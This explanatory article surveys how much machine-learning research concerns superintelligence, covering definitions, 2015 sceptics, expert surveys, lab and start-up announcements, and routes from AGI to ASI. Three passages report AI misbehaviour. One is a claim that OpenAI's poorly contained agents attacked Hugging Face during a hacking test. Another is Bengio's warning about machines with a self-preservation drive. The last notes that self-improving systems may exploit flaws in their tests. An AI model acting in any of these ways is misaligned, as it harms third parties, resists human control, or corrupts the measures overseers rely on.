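# How Much Machine-Learning Research Is About Superintelligence

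## What superintelligence is and what counts as working on it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from physics and programming to strategy and persuasion. The idea dates from the 1960s, but in 2015 journalists and prominent AI researchers could still say that it was barely a research topic. By 2026, several companies had named it as their goal.

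Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's AI systems are built with it. Some people say almost none of its research is about superintelligence, and others say most of the research at the largest companies is. They disagree partly because they mean different things by superintelligence and by working on it.

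### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

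In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave the word its usual meaning: an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific invention, wisdom and social skill. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote a shorter definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

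More recent writers have set the bar higher. A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes it as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The MIT professor Max Tegmark gave CBS News the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The most exact definition is in *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They require at least a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also finish much sooner, say ten times faster. Bostrom ruled out the scientific community as a candidate for superintelligence, whereas Genewein and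 colleagues measure a system against a group about the size of a whole research field, so a machine could easily pass Bostrom's test and fail theirs.

### How it differs from AGI and from a chess computer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. It is a lower bar than superintelligence, though how much lower depends on the definition. The journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has drifted since. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and gives AI systems a score from 0 to 100 percent, based on adapted human psychological tests of ten abilities.

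OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is much more demanding. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists it beside a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system that outperforms people at most paid work is already some way past matching them, so a researcher who works on AGI in OpenAI's sense is close to working on superintelligence, while one who works on AGI in the median-person sense may not be.

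Superintelligence is different from beating every human at one task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed human play at Go, chess and shogi. Bostrom calls such programs "domain-specific" superintelligence, and Erler and Müller distinguish them from superintelligence proper because they are useless outside their domain. "Levels of AGI", a widely used grid by Morris and colleagues, makes the same distinction by rating systems on performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid. At the top level, where a system outperforms 100 percent of humans, the narrow column lists AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The general column lists artificial superintelligence, marked "not yet achieved".

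Sorting AI into "narrow" and "general" is too coarse for current models. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this split and propose five degrees of generality instead. Test results support this criticism. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues note that in 2026 AI also translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Such models are far from narrow and are superhuman at some tasks, but they fall short of being superhuman at nearly everything.

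There is a more basic reason why the borders blur. Genewein and colleagues lean on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines the intelligence of a system π as its performance summed over every task a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such tasks μ. V(π, μ) is how well the system does on the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this number in practice, but it is useful as a concept because it puts all systems on one continuous line, with AGI a region somewhere along it and superintelligence a region much further up. No point on the line separates research on AGI from research on superintelligence.

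Some work on superintelligence doesn't use the word, and some writing that uses it is about ordinary AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) rejects AGI as a goal and argues for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which is close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in the federal government's official communications, as El Español reported in *Qué es la Superinteligencia* (2026). The companies that signed a safety agreement with Trump the same day also adopted the word, though none of them claims to have reached superintelligence. Tom's Guide, in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, objected that using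 the label does not make it accurate. Because of this rebranding, a word count from October 2026 onward will include a good deal of writing about ordinary chatbots and data centres.

### Frontier labs and automated AI research

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few organisations can afford this training, and companies can keep their findings private, so the work of these labs is the hardest part of the field to measure from outside.

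Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, including building their own successors. Many people expect it to lead to superintelligence because each better system would speed up the development of the next. This is Good's argument, with today's models in place of the ultraintelligent machine.

It is unclear whether the loop would run that far. Genewein and colleagues point out that training and experiments would still take time, computing power, energy and money without human involvement, and that repeated self-improvement often levels off, as it did with AlphaZero. The expectation that the loop could lead to superintelligence still affects any count of research on it, because an engineer who teaches a model to write better training code may see the work as a step toward superintelligence, even though the code won't show this.

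### Building it, making it safe, studying it

"Working on superintelligence" covers three activities that have little in common day to day.

Building work is research meant to produce superintelligence, or general ability that the researchers expect to lead to it. For example, a team at a frontier lab does building work when it trains a model to plan and run machine-learning experiments so that the model can help make a stronger one.

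Safety work on superintelligence is research on keeping systems smarter than people under control and acting in line with human aims. Good raised this problem in his remark about docility. An example would be a project on how a person could catch a deliberate mistake in a proof or program they could never have written. Such work is a small part of AI safety research, the wider field of making AI systems behave as intended, most of which deals with present models. For example, stopping a chatbot from giving out weapon instructions is AI safety research, but the chatbot need not be smarter than people.

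The study of superintelligence is theory, forecasting and policy work that does not involve building or securing superintelligent systems. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, describes four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence (larger models and more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI), lists what might slow progress on each, and proposes research questions. It does not train a model or test a safeguard.

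In an imaginary lab of 1,000 researchers, 600 make general models more capable because they expect this to lead to superintelligence, 15 work on controlling a system smarter than its overseers, 5 write forecasts, and the other 380 improve products. The claim that few people there work on superintelligence is true if it means safety work or study, but false if it means building work. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that the industry has no adequate plan for controlling it. CBS News reported both statements in one article. They are compatible, because Coxon objected to work on building superintelligence and the AI Futures Project to a lack of work on controlling it.

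Building work is the hardest of the three kinds to identify because its definition depends on what researchers expect. Two teams might run the same experiment on long programming tasks, one to sell a coding tool and the other as a step toward automated AI research.

### Five things to count

Evidence about the size of any of these activities comes in five forms. None of them measures the thing itself.

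| What one can count | What the count can miss |
| --- | --- |
| Papers | Labs do not publish everything, and authors may describe the same goal in other words. |
| People | A head count treats someone who gives the subject one afternoon a week like someone who does nothing else, unless the counter converts everyone to full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people). |
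| Money | One budget can pay for a commercial product and a step toward superintelligence, and company accounts need not separate them. |
| Computing power | Theory and policy need almost none, so a busy group of mathematicians or lawyers barely registers. |
| Stated opinions | People may say one thing and spend their days on another, and their answers depend on how the question defines superintelligence. |

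Different measures err in different directions. Paper counts understate work on building superintelligence because some lab work is unpublished. Measuring by computing power will make building look far larger than studying, however many people do the studying, because training a large model takes vast amounts of computing power and writing a forecast takes only a laptop. A figure for one kind of work by one measure therefore cannot be used as a figure for the others.

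### A small share, a small number, and too little

Anyone who claims that "little" machine-learning research concerns superintelligence needs to say whether they mean the amount of research or its share of the field, because the two can easily move in opposite directions when a field grows this fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of the world's 100,000 machine-learning researchers do safety work on superintelligence, a share of 0.3 percent. If 600 out of 300,000 do so some years later, their number has doubled but their share has fallen to 0.2 percent.

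Whether 600 people are too few is a value judgement, so counting them can inform the answer but not settle it. The answer depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive, how bad a failure would be, and whether more people could do anything useful now. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar responds to Bostrom's suggestion that the danger should lead people to delay or rethink progress in AI. Agar grants that AI raises problems nobody can solve at present, but he counts unfriendly superintelligence among those that people can reasonably expect to solve in time. A reader who agrees with him could think 600 people is plenty. The AI Futures Project, which thinks superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years, would consider it far too few.

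## The view that superintelligence is hardly a research topic

In January 2015 Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in worrying publicly about machine superintelligence. The journalist Erik Sofge replied in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) that the three had no indication that superintelligence was a tangible threat, "or even a serious research priority". Many people still hold some form of the view that outsiders talk about superintelligence while hardly anyone in the field works on it.

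### What researchers said in 2015

Sofge based his reply on interviews with researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most of today's leading AI systems. Two of them had founded Vicarious, a start-up in which Musk had invested to keep an eye on AI. Musk had also written that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, so Sofge asked how much time and money Vicarious spent on guarding against superintelligence. He concluded from co-founder D. Scott Phoenix's answer that the company was doing nothing about it and that the subject was "simply not on their radar".

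Popular Science's March issue carried a shorter story, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. In it Dileep George, the other founder of Vicarious, said the AI community was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, thought human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence moot for the foreseeable future. Yoshua Bengio, who led the machine-learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, said people in his field worried about fear-mongering. He thought it could turn away investors and students, and might even lead somebody to attack researchers.

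None of them said that nobody was working on superintelligence. Two weeks before the piece on Gates, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on research priorities for AI, with a companion document that included a section on superintelligence. Korbonits (2015) pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence* that LeCun and Bengio had both signed the letter. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) acknowledged that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence but put them in "the extreme minority". Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, thought the problem deserved the attention of "a few people", whom he compared to theoretical physicists who calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe.

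Popular Science soon had to add an update after Musk gave the institute $10 million to hand out as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. The magazine conceded that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence right away.

### The argument and its weak step

The researchers never set out their case as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. AI researchers know what their field is working on.
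2. They work on narrow problems.
3. Nobody knows a path from these problems to superintelligence.
4. So superintelligence is not a subject of research.

There was good evidence that AI research was narrow. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) described much of it as teaching computers very specialised tasks, such as playing Go or reading mammograms, and treated general intelligence as a small speciality with its own conference. LeCun, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, said that engineers could build machines with superhuman ability in very narrow domains, such as a $30 toy that wins at chess, but did not know how to build AGI. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), Bengio said that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples and in specialised ways. He said "That's not what we're doing" when asked about AI that improves itself until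 people lose control of it.

Vicarious fits the argument badly, though. The company was trying to develop human-level AI (Freethink, *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*). In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'*, George (2016) expected this to take many years and several fundamental discoveries, and looked forward to superintelligent AI that could address climate change and cure diseases. So Vicarious had no safety work on superintelligence, which is what Sofge had asked about. Whether it was working on building superintelligence depends on how far beyond human level the founders expected their research to lead.

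The weakest step in the argument is the last one, because people can research a thing without knowing how to make it, as physicists did for decades with fusion power. Selman's comparison with cosmic catastrophes also weakens his own side's case, because the physicists who study those catastrophes are doing research. If nobody knows a path to superintelligence, that is a reason to expect little work on building it, and perhaps to doubt that safety work can achieve much yet. It does not show that theory, forecasting or safety work is absent.

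Many of the quotations circulating at the time didn't address how much research was about superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) collected several of them. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that people confuse intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman of Brown University called it unrealistic to fear that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to consciousness. All three statements could be true even if hundreds of people were trying to build a superintelligent machine.

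### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Etzioni tried to gather data on researchers' views instead of relying on quotations. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for the field, sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he cited Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

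Eighty fellows answered, or 41 percent.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that he had never asked the experts about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was one of the best-known people warning about the risk. They also noted that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 percent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They argued that a distant date is no reason to ignore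 a catastrophe, since the same reasoning would let people ignore climate change.

Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which did ask about harm. They wrote that more than half of the respondents from the list of most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity. That evidence is also thin, because, as Walsh points out, only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from that list. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, where one would expect enthusiasm.

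Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data. The fellows' forecasts have been right so far, since none of them expected superintelligence by March 2026 and it had not arrived by then. But Etzioni asked when it would come, not what anyone was working on, so his poll cannot show how much research there was on it. Later surveys used more careful questions and larger groups.

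### Alexander's list

The blogger Scott Alexander had complained a year earlier that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015), he responded with a list of prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or about the possibility that it would arrive soon. He named ten contemporaries, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good as forerunners.

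The list included Russell, who said that control and safety would become central to AI as the field matured, just as containing the reaction is a primary problem in fusion research. It also included Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), who saw a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of people then alive. Shane Legg's inclusion counts most against Sofge's argument. He had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Superintelligence* and co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. A journalist asking whether a company was thinking about superintelligence would have got a different answer at DeepMind than at Vicarious.

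Still, taking a subject seriously is different from researching it. Going by Alexander's evidence, six of the ten had written a thesis, paper or book on superintelligence or on machines overtaking people: Legg, Marcus Hutter, Steve Omohundro, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Murray Shanahan and Hans Moravec. For the other four, he cites talks, interviews and web pages. Andrew Davison, for example, worked on robot vision and had posted his thoughts on his website about the coming "singularity" (the point at which machines surpass people and change becomes impossible to follow).

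Alexander didn't think the two lists showed a real controversy. The sceptics mainly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he and the leaders of the AI-risk movement agreed with both points. He found that LeCun had said people should think about even a very unlikely AI uprising and set up precautionary panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering became common. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified time and effort. Alexander joked that the sceptics and the believers both wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without any panic.

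He did see one serious disagreement, about whether people could wait and deal with the problem when it came, or whether a sudden jump in ability would leave no time to prepare. But the joke also supports Sofge's view. If the believers were asking for a couple of people, then both camps assumed that very few were working on superintelligence in 2015, and they disagreed about whether that was a reasonable number.

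### The view in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have announced superintelligence as their goal, so recent sceptics can't say that the subject gets no attention. They say that the companies are pursuing something nobody knows how to make.

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* late in 2025 after hearing an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Newport complained that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. He compared this to a speaker at a bioethics conference lecturing for an hour on the best fence for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, while the audience wonders why the speaker expects anyone to clone a dinosaur. Newport wrote that people like Yudkowsky, when pressed, avoid the question by falling back on the kind of intelligence explosion Good described.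 The complaint is partly fair, because Good's argument starts from the first superintelligent machine and doesn't explain how to build it.

One reader of Newport's blog, a safety researcher who shared his doubts about large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT), gave a strong reply. The reader argued that human brains run on some algorithm, so a machine could in principle run a similar one, faster and at larger scale. Twenty years is long enough for someone to find it, and people plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure. The reader also corrected the analogy. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and nearly all of them thought it possible and argued only about whether it would take five years or fifteen, then somebody should be giving talks about the fences needed to contain it.

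Newport returned to the subject in September 2026, after Anthropic employees said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* says "We have no idea how to create such machines" and adds that enlarging today's language models would not be nearly enough. Although Newport denies that the goal is reachable, he describes a good deal of research aimed at it and blames that pursuit for reckless behaviour. By his account, OpenAI let poorly contained agents attack the AI company Hugging Face because it wanted a good result on a hacking test, which it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. If he is right about the motive, that experiment was work on building superintelligence, even if OpenAI's expectations are mistaken.

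Another form of the argument is that nobody can ban what does not exist. Beege Welborn (2026) titled an October 2026 blog post *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*. The best-known target of this objection is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the signatories ranged from AI scientists to celebrities and faith leaders. Futurism's *Steves Unite* remarked that the signatories treat superintelligence as technically achievable, which some experts doubt.

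The objection has some merit as a point about law. Many countries have outlawed human reproductive cloning, which nobody is known to have done, but their legislators could name the procedure. For superintelligence, they would have to restrict a stand-in, such as training runs above a certain size, and might stop the wrong projects. Russell, who backed the statement, told The Decoder that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and that it proposed requiring adequate safety measures. The difficulty of writing such a law is not evidence of how many researchers are trying to build superintelligence.

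Some critics reject the concept itself. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quoted in August 2026, argue that people and machines don't share a single scale of intelligence, since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a problem for anyone who ranks systems by one number, but less so for Bostrom's definition, which doesn't depend on a single scale. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, called superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" in an essay excerpted by Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. He noted that the people who predict it most loudly are building the systems they warn about. This is a good reason to discount what companies say about their aims, but researchers in 2015 had an incentive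 to play down superintelligence. Bengio feared that alarm would drive away investors, and LeCun had warned that hype had already "killed AI four times".

The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) accepts nearly all the recent progress in AI but doubts its consequences. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. Similarly, the writer expects AI to do best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and to hit bottlenecks in slow, messy work such as curing cancer. If so, superintelligence would matter less than its builders hope. But they could still be building it, and much of AI research is itself coding and mathematics, where the writer expects AI to do best.

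### What progress has overturned

The premise that researchers work on narrow problems has held up worst. In 2016 Bengio told Knight that machines were still far from being able to read a paragraph and answer any question about it as a person would. Chatbots now do this routinely. In 2015 Selman doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers might be fundamental. OpenAI's models have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge. The Korea Times reported both in an article that argued for scepticism.

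Even recent doubts have quickly become outdated. In late 2025 Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. The half-million-line translation that Genewein and colleagues mention followed within a year.

The premise that researchers know what their field is working on was doubtful in 2015, since Legg and LeCun would have described the field differently. It is weaker now that frontier labs do so much of the work in private. George had expected the steps toward human-level AI to be shared publicly, "not hidden away", because they would be worth celebrating.

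The premise that nobody knows a path to superintelligence is still partly true. Nobody has shown a method that reliably leads there, and Newport may turn out to be right that several key discoveries are missing. Bostrom told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of improving itself but cannot learn continually on the job, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. But there is now a candidate path, automated AI research, and companies are spending money on it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Sceptics have a much better case about speed than about direction.

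Bengio himself has become much more worried about superintelligence. Around 2015 he told Popular Science that what worried his field was the fear-mongering. In 2016 he thought that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences of AI, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over. In May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he said he was "pretty much aligned" with the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and that the dangers needed to be taken seriously by governments and the public, "not by just a few researchers" (Fortune, 2023). In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he asked readers to consider whether, within ten years, people would know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. In October 2025 Fortune reported him as saying that the most advanced systems could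 surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and that building much smarter machines with a drive to preserve themselves would be like creating a competitor to humanity.

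## The view that leading labs are working toward superintelligence

People who think superintelligence is already a large research topic mostly cite statements by AI companies. Several of the best-funded developers say publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and OpenAI has given dates for intermediate steps. People who hold this view give little weight to how rarely the word appears in papers, because companies do much of the work and publish only part of it.

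### What OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have announced

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". TIME reported this alongside his remark a month earlier that AGI would matter less than people expected and that a long stretch of progress would lead from it to superintelligence. If he is right, OpenAI can pursue superintelligence by continuing the same work after people begin to call the result AGI, without starting a second project.

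In October 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to have an AI system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company planned to follow this with a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Altman conceded that the company might fail completely.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour by mid-August (Fortune, 2026). If one accepts OpenAI's method of converting a program's effort into days, AI systems were already doing about three times as much research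 labour as its employees.

A 2026 OpenAI company note, as TechRadar summarised it, listed three priorities: building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy, and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Calling OpenAI a superintelligence project leaves out the last two.

Meta's announcement is harder to interpret. In 2025 it gathered its leading AI researchers into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Brodsky, in *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, reported that Meta was spending billions on an AI that it said could rival or exceed human abilities across disciplines. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes the goal as "personal superintelligence", an AI in devices such as smart glasses that manages information, anticipates needs and helps people reach their goals. A good assistant could do all this without being smarter than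 its owner. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, told Brodsky that technology leaders were normalizing ideas once dismissed as speculation. He was talking about rhetoric, and he is plainly right about that. Ten years earlier, Meta's own director of AI research had called even human-level AI a perhaps hopeless goal.

Microsoft followed in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people.

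### Three start-ups that name the goal, and many that don't

The most direct statements come from neolabs, recent start-ups that put research before products and are usually founded by well-known AI researchers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, the company intends to make its systems more capable while keeping safety ahead, so by its own account it does both building and safety work. It has raised about $8 billion, most of it from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Bellan reported at the time that Nvidia credited the company with significant research milestones, but Nvidia is a poor judge because it invests in the company and sells it chips.

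David Silver was a leading researcher at DeepMind until he left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by his investors Huang and Lin, gives the company's mission as "to make first contact with superintelligence". Today's language models learn first by predicting huge amounts of human text. Silver wants to skip this step and train a system entirely by reinforcement learning, so that it learns everything, from basic movement to new science, by acting and seeing what earns a reward. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without studying human games. The main thing the company has to find out is whether the method works without the fixed rules and clear winners of a board game. It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026).

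Recursive Superintelligence wants to have AI do AI research. Its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, called AI that "recursively improves itself" the fastest path to superintelligence. The plan, according to its investor GV, relies on AI being code and now being able to write code. The system is supposed to find its own weaknesses, write tests for them, run experiments and rewrite its own program. The company's first target is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that would work on AI before moving on to medicine, batteries and fusion.

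These three belong to a much larger group, and estimates of its size vary. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. The investment firm Radical Ventures counted more than 40. The largest figure comes from another investor, Leonis Capital, whose analysis appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026).

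| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | two years |
| Radical Ventures | more than 40 | $40 billion | three years |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | since 2024 |

Leonis includes companies working on robots and on AI for science, which goes some way to explaining the gap.

There seems to be no published figure for how many of the 29 name superintelligence as their aim. Kahn's description of it as the stated mission of neolabs in general is too broad. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, says it wants AI that extends human will and judgement. Humans& wants to help people collaborate, and Periodic Labs wants to automate research in physics and chemistry, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Axios' *Big-name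 AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) observed that many founders who had left the big labs were choosing areas they thought their old employers neglected, such as safety or an understanding of the physical world.

At least three neolabs are working toward superintelligence. If Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable and Recursive are all on The Economist's list, they make up about a tenth of its labs. They have raised nearly $10 billion, which would be more than 40 percent of the list's funding if The Economist's total includes all of that money. Radical Ventures used a looser category, neolabs pursuing general intelligence, and put its share of funding at $15 billion out of $40 billion. By either measure, a minority of neolabs is pursuing very general AI, with a large part of the funding.

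Some companies are hard to classify as working toward superintelligence or not. Jeff Dean, a long-time leader of Google's AI research, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate research. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects it mainly to use other companies' models and, in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, questions whether it counts as an AGI company. If Recursive is right about the fastest path to superintelligence, Discovery Loop may be on that path without saying so.

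### Google DeepMind's paper on what comes after AGI

In June 2026, fourteen researchers, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, published *From AGI to ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). All of them did the work at Google DeepMind or while employed there.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparing the machine with experts using the technology of 2010. They chose an older date because experts with unlimited time and modern tools could, in principle, build a superintelligence and use it to find the answer, so no machine could beat them. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of people can add nothing to its performance, but rejected it partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results they find worthwhile.

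Of the four routes to superintelligence that they describe, the simplest is to keep scaling up. Over the past decade, by their estimates, each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. The factors multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

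They round this down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the amount of useful computation after allowing for better algorithms. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Money, energy or training data could run out first. The method could also reach a ceiling, for instance if a model trained on human concepts cannot form new ones.

Discovering a new kind of algorithm could get past such a ceiling, but its advantages may appear only at a large scale, and somebody would have to pay for that scale without knowing whether the method works. Large groups of cooperating AIs are an attractive route because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program. But coordination gets harder as a group grows, and nobody yet knows which problems a thousand copies solve better than one bigger model.

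The remaining route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. It gets the most attention because of the mathematics of growth. Suppose C stands for the ability of AI systems and k is a constant. With ordinary exponential growth, progress is proportional to C:

dC/dt = k·C

Each doubling then takes equally long. If better systems also make research itself more productive, the rate could instead depend on the square of C:

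dC/dt = k·C²

If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the source of the phrase "technological singularity". Real systems run into limits long before infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, though they say nobody knows where it would flatten.

They mention one limit less obvious than money or energy. A self-improving system needs some measure of whether the new version is better than the old one. Under strong pressure to score well, it may reach the top of every available test or exploit flaws in the tests. Nobody has a practical test of general ability that works beyond the human level.

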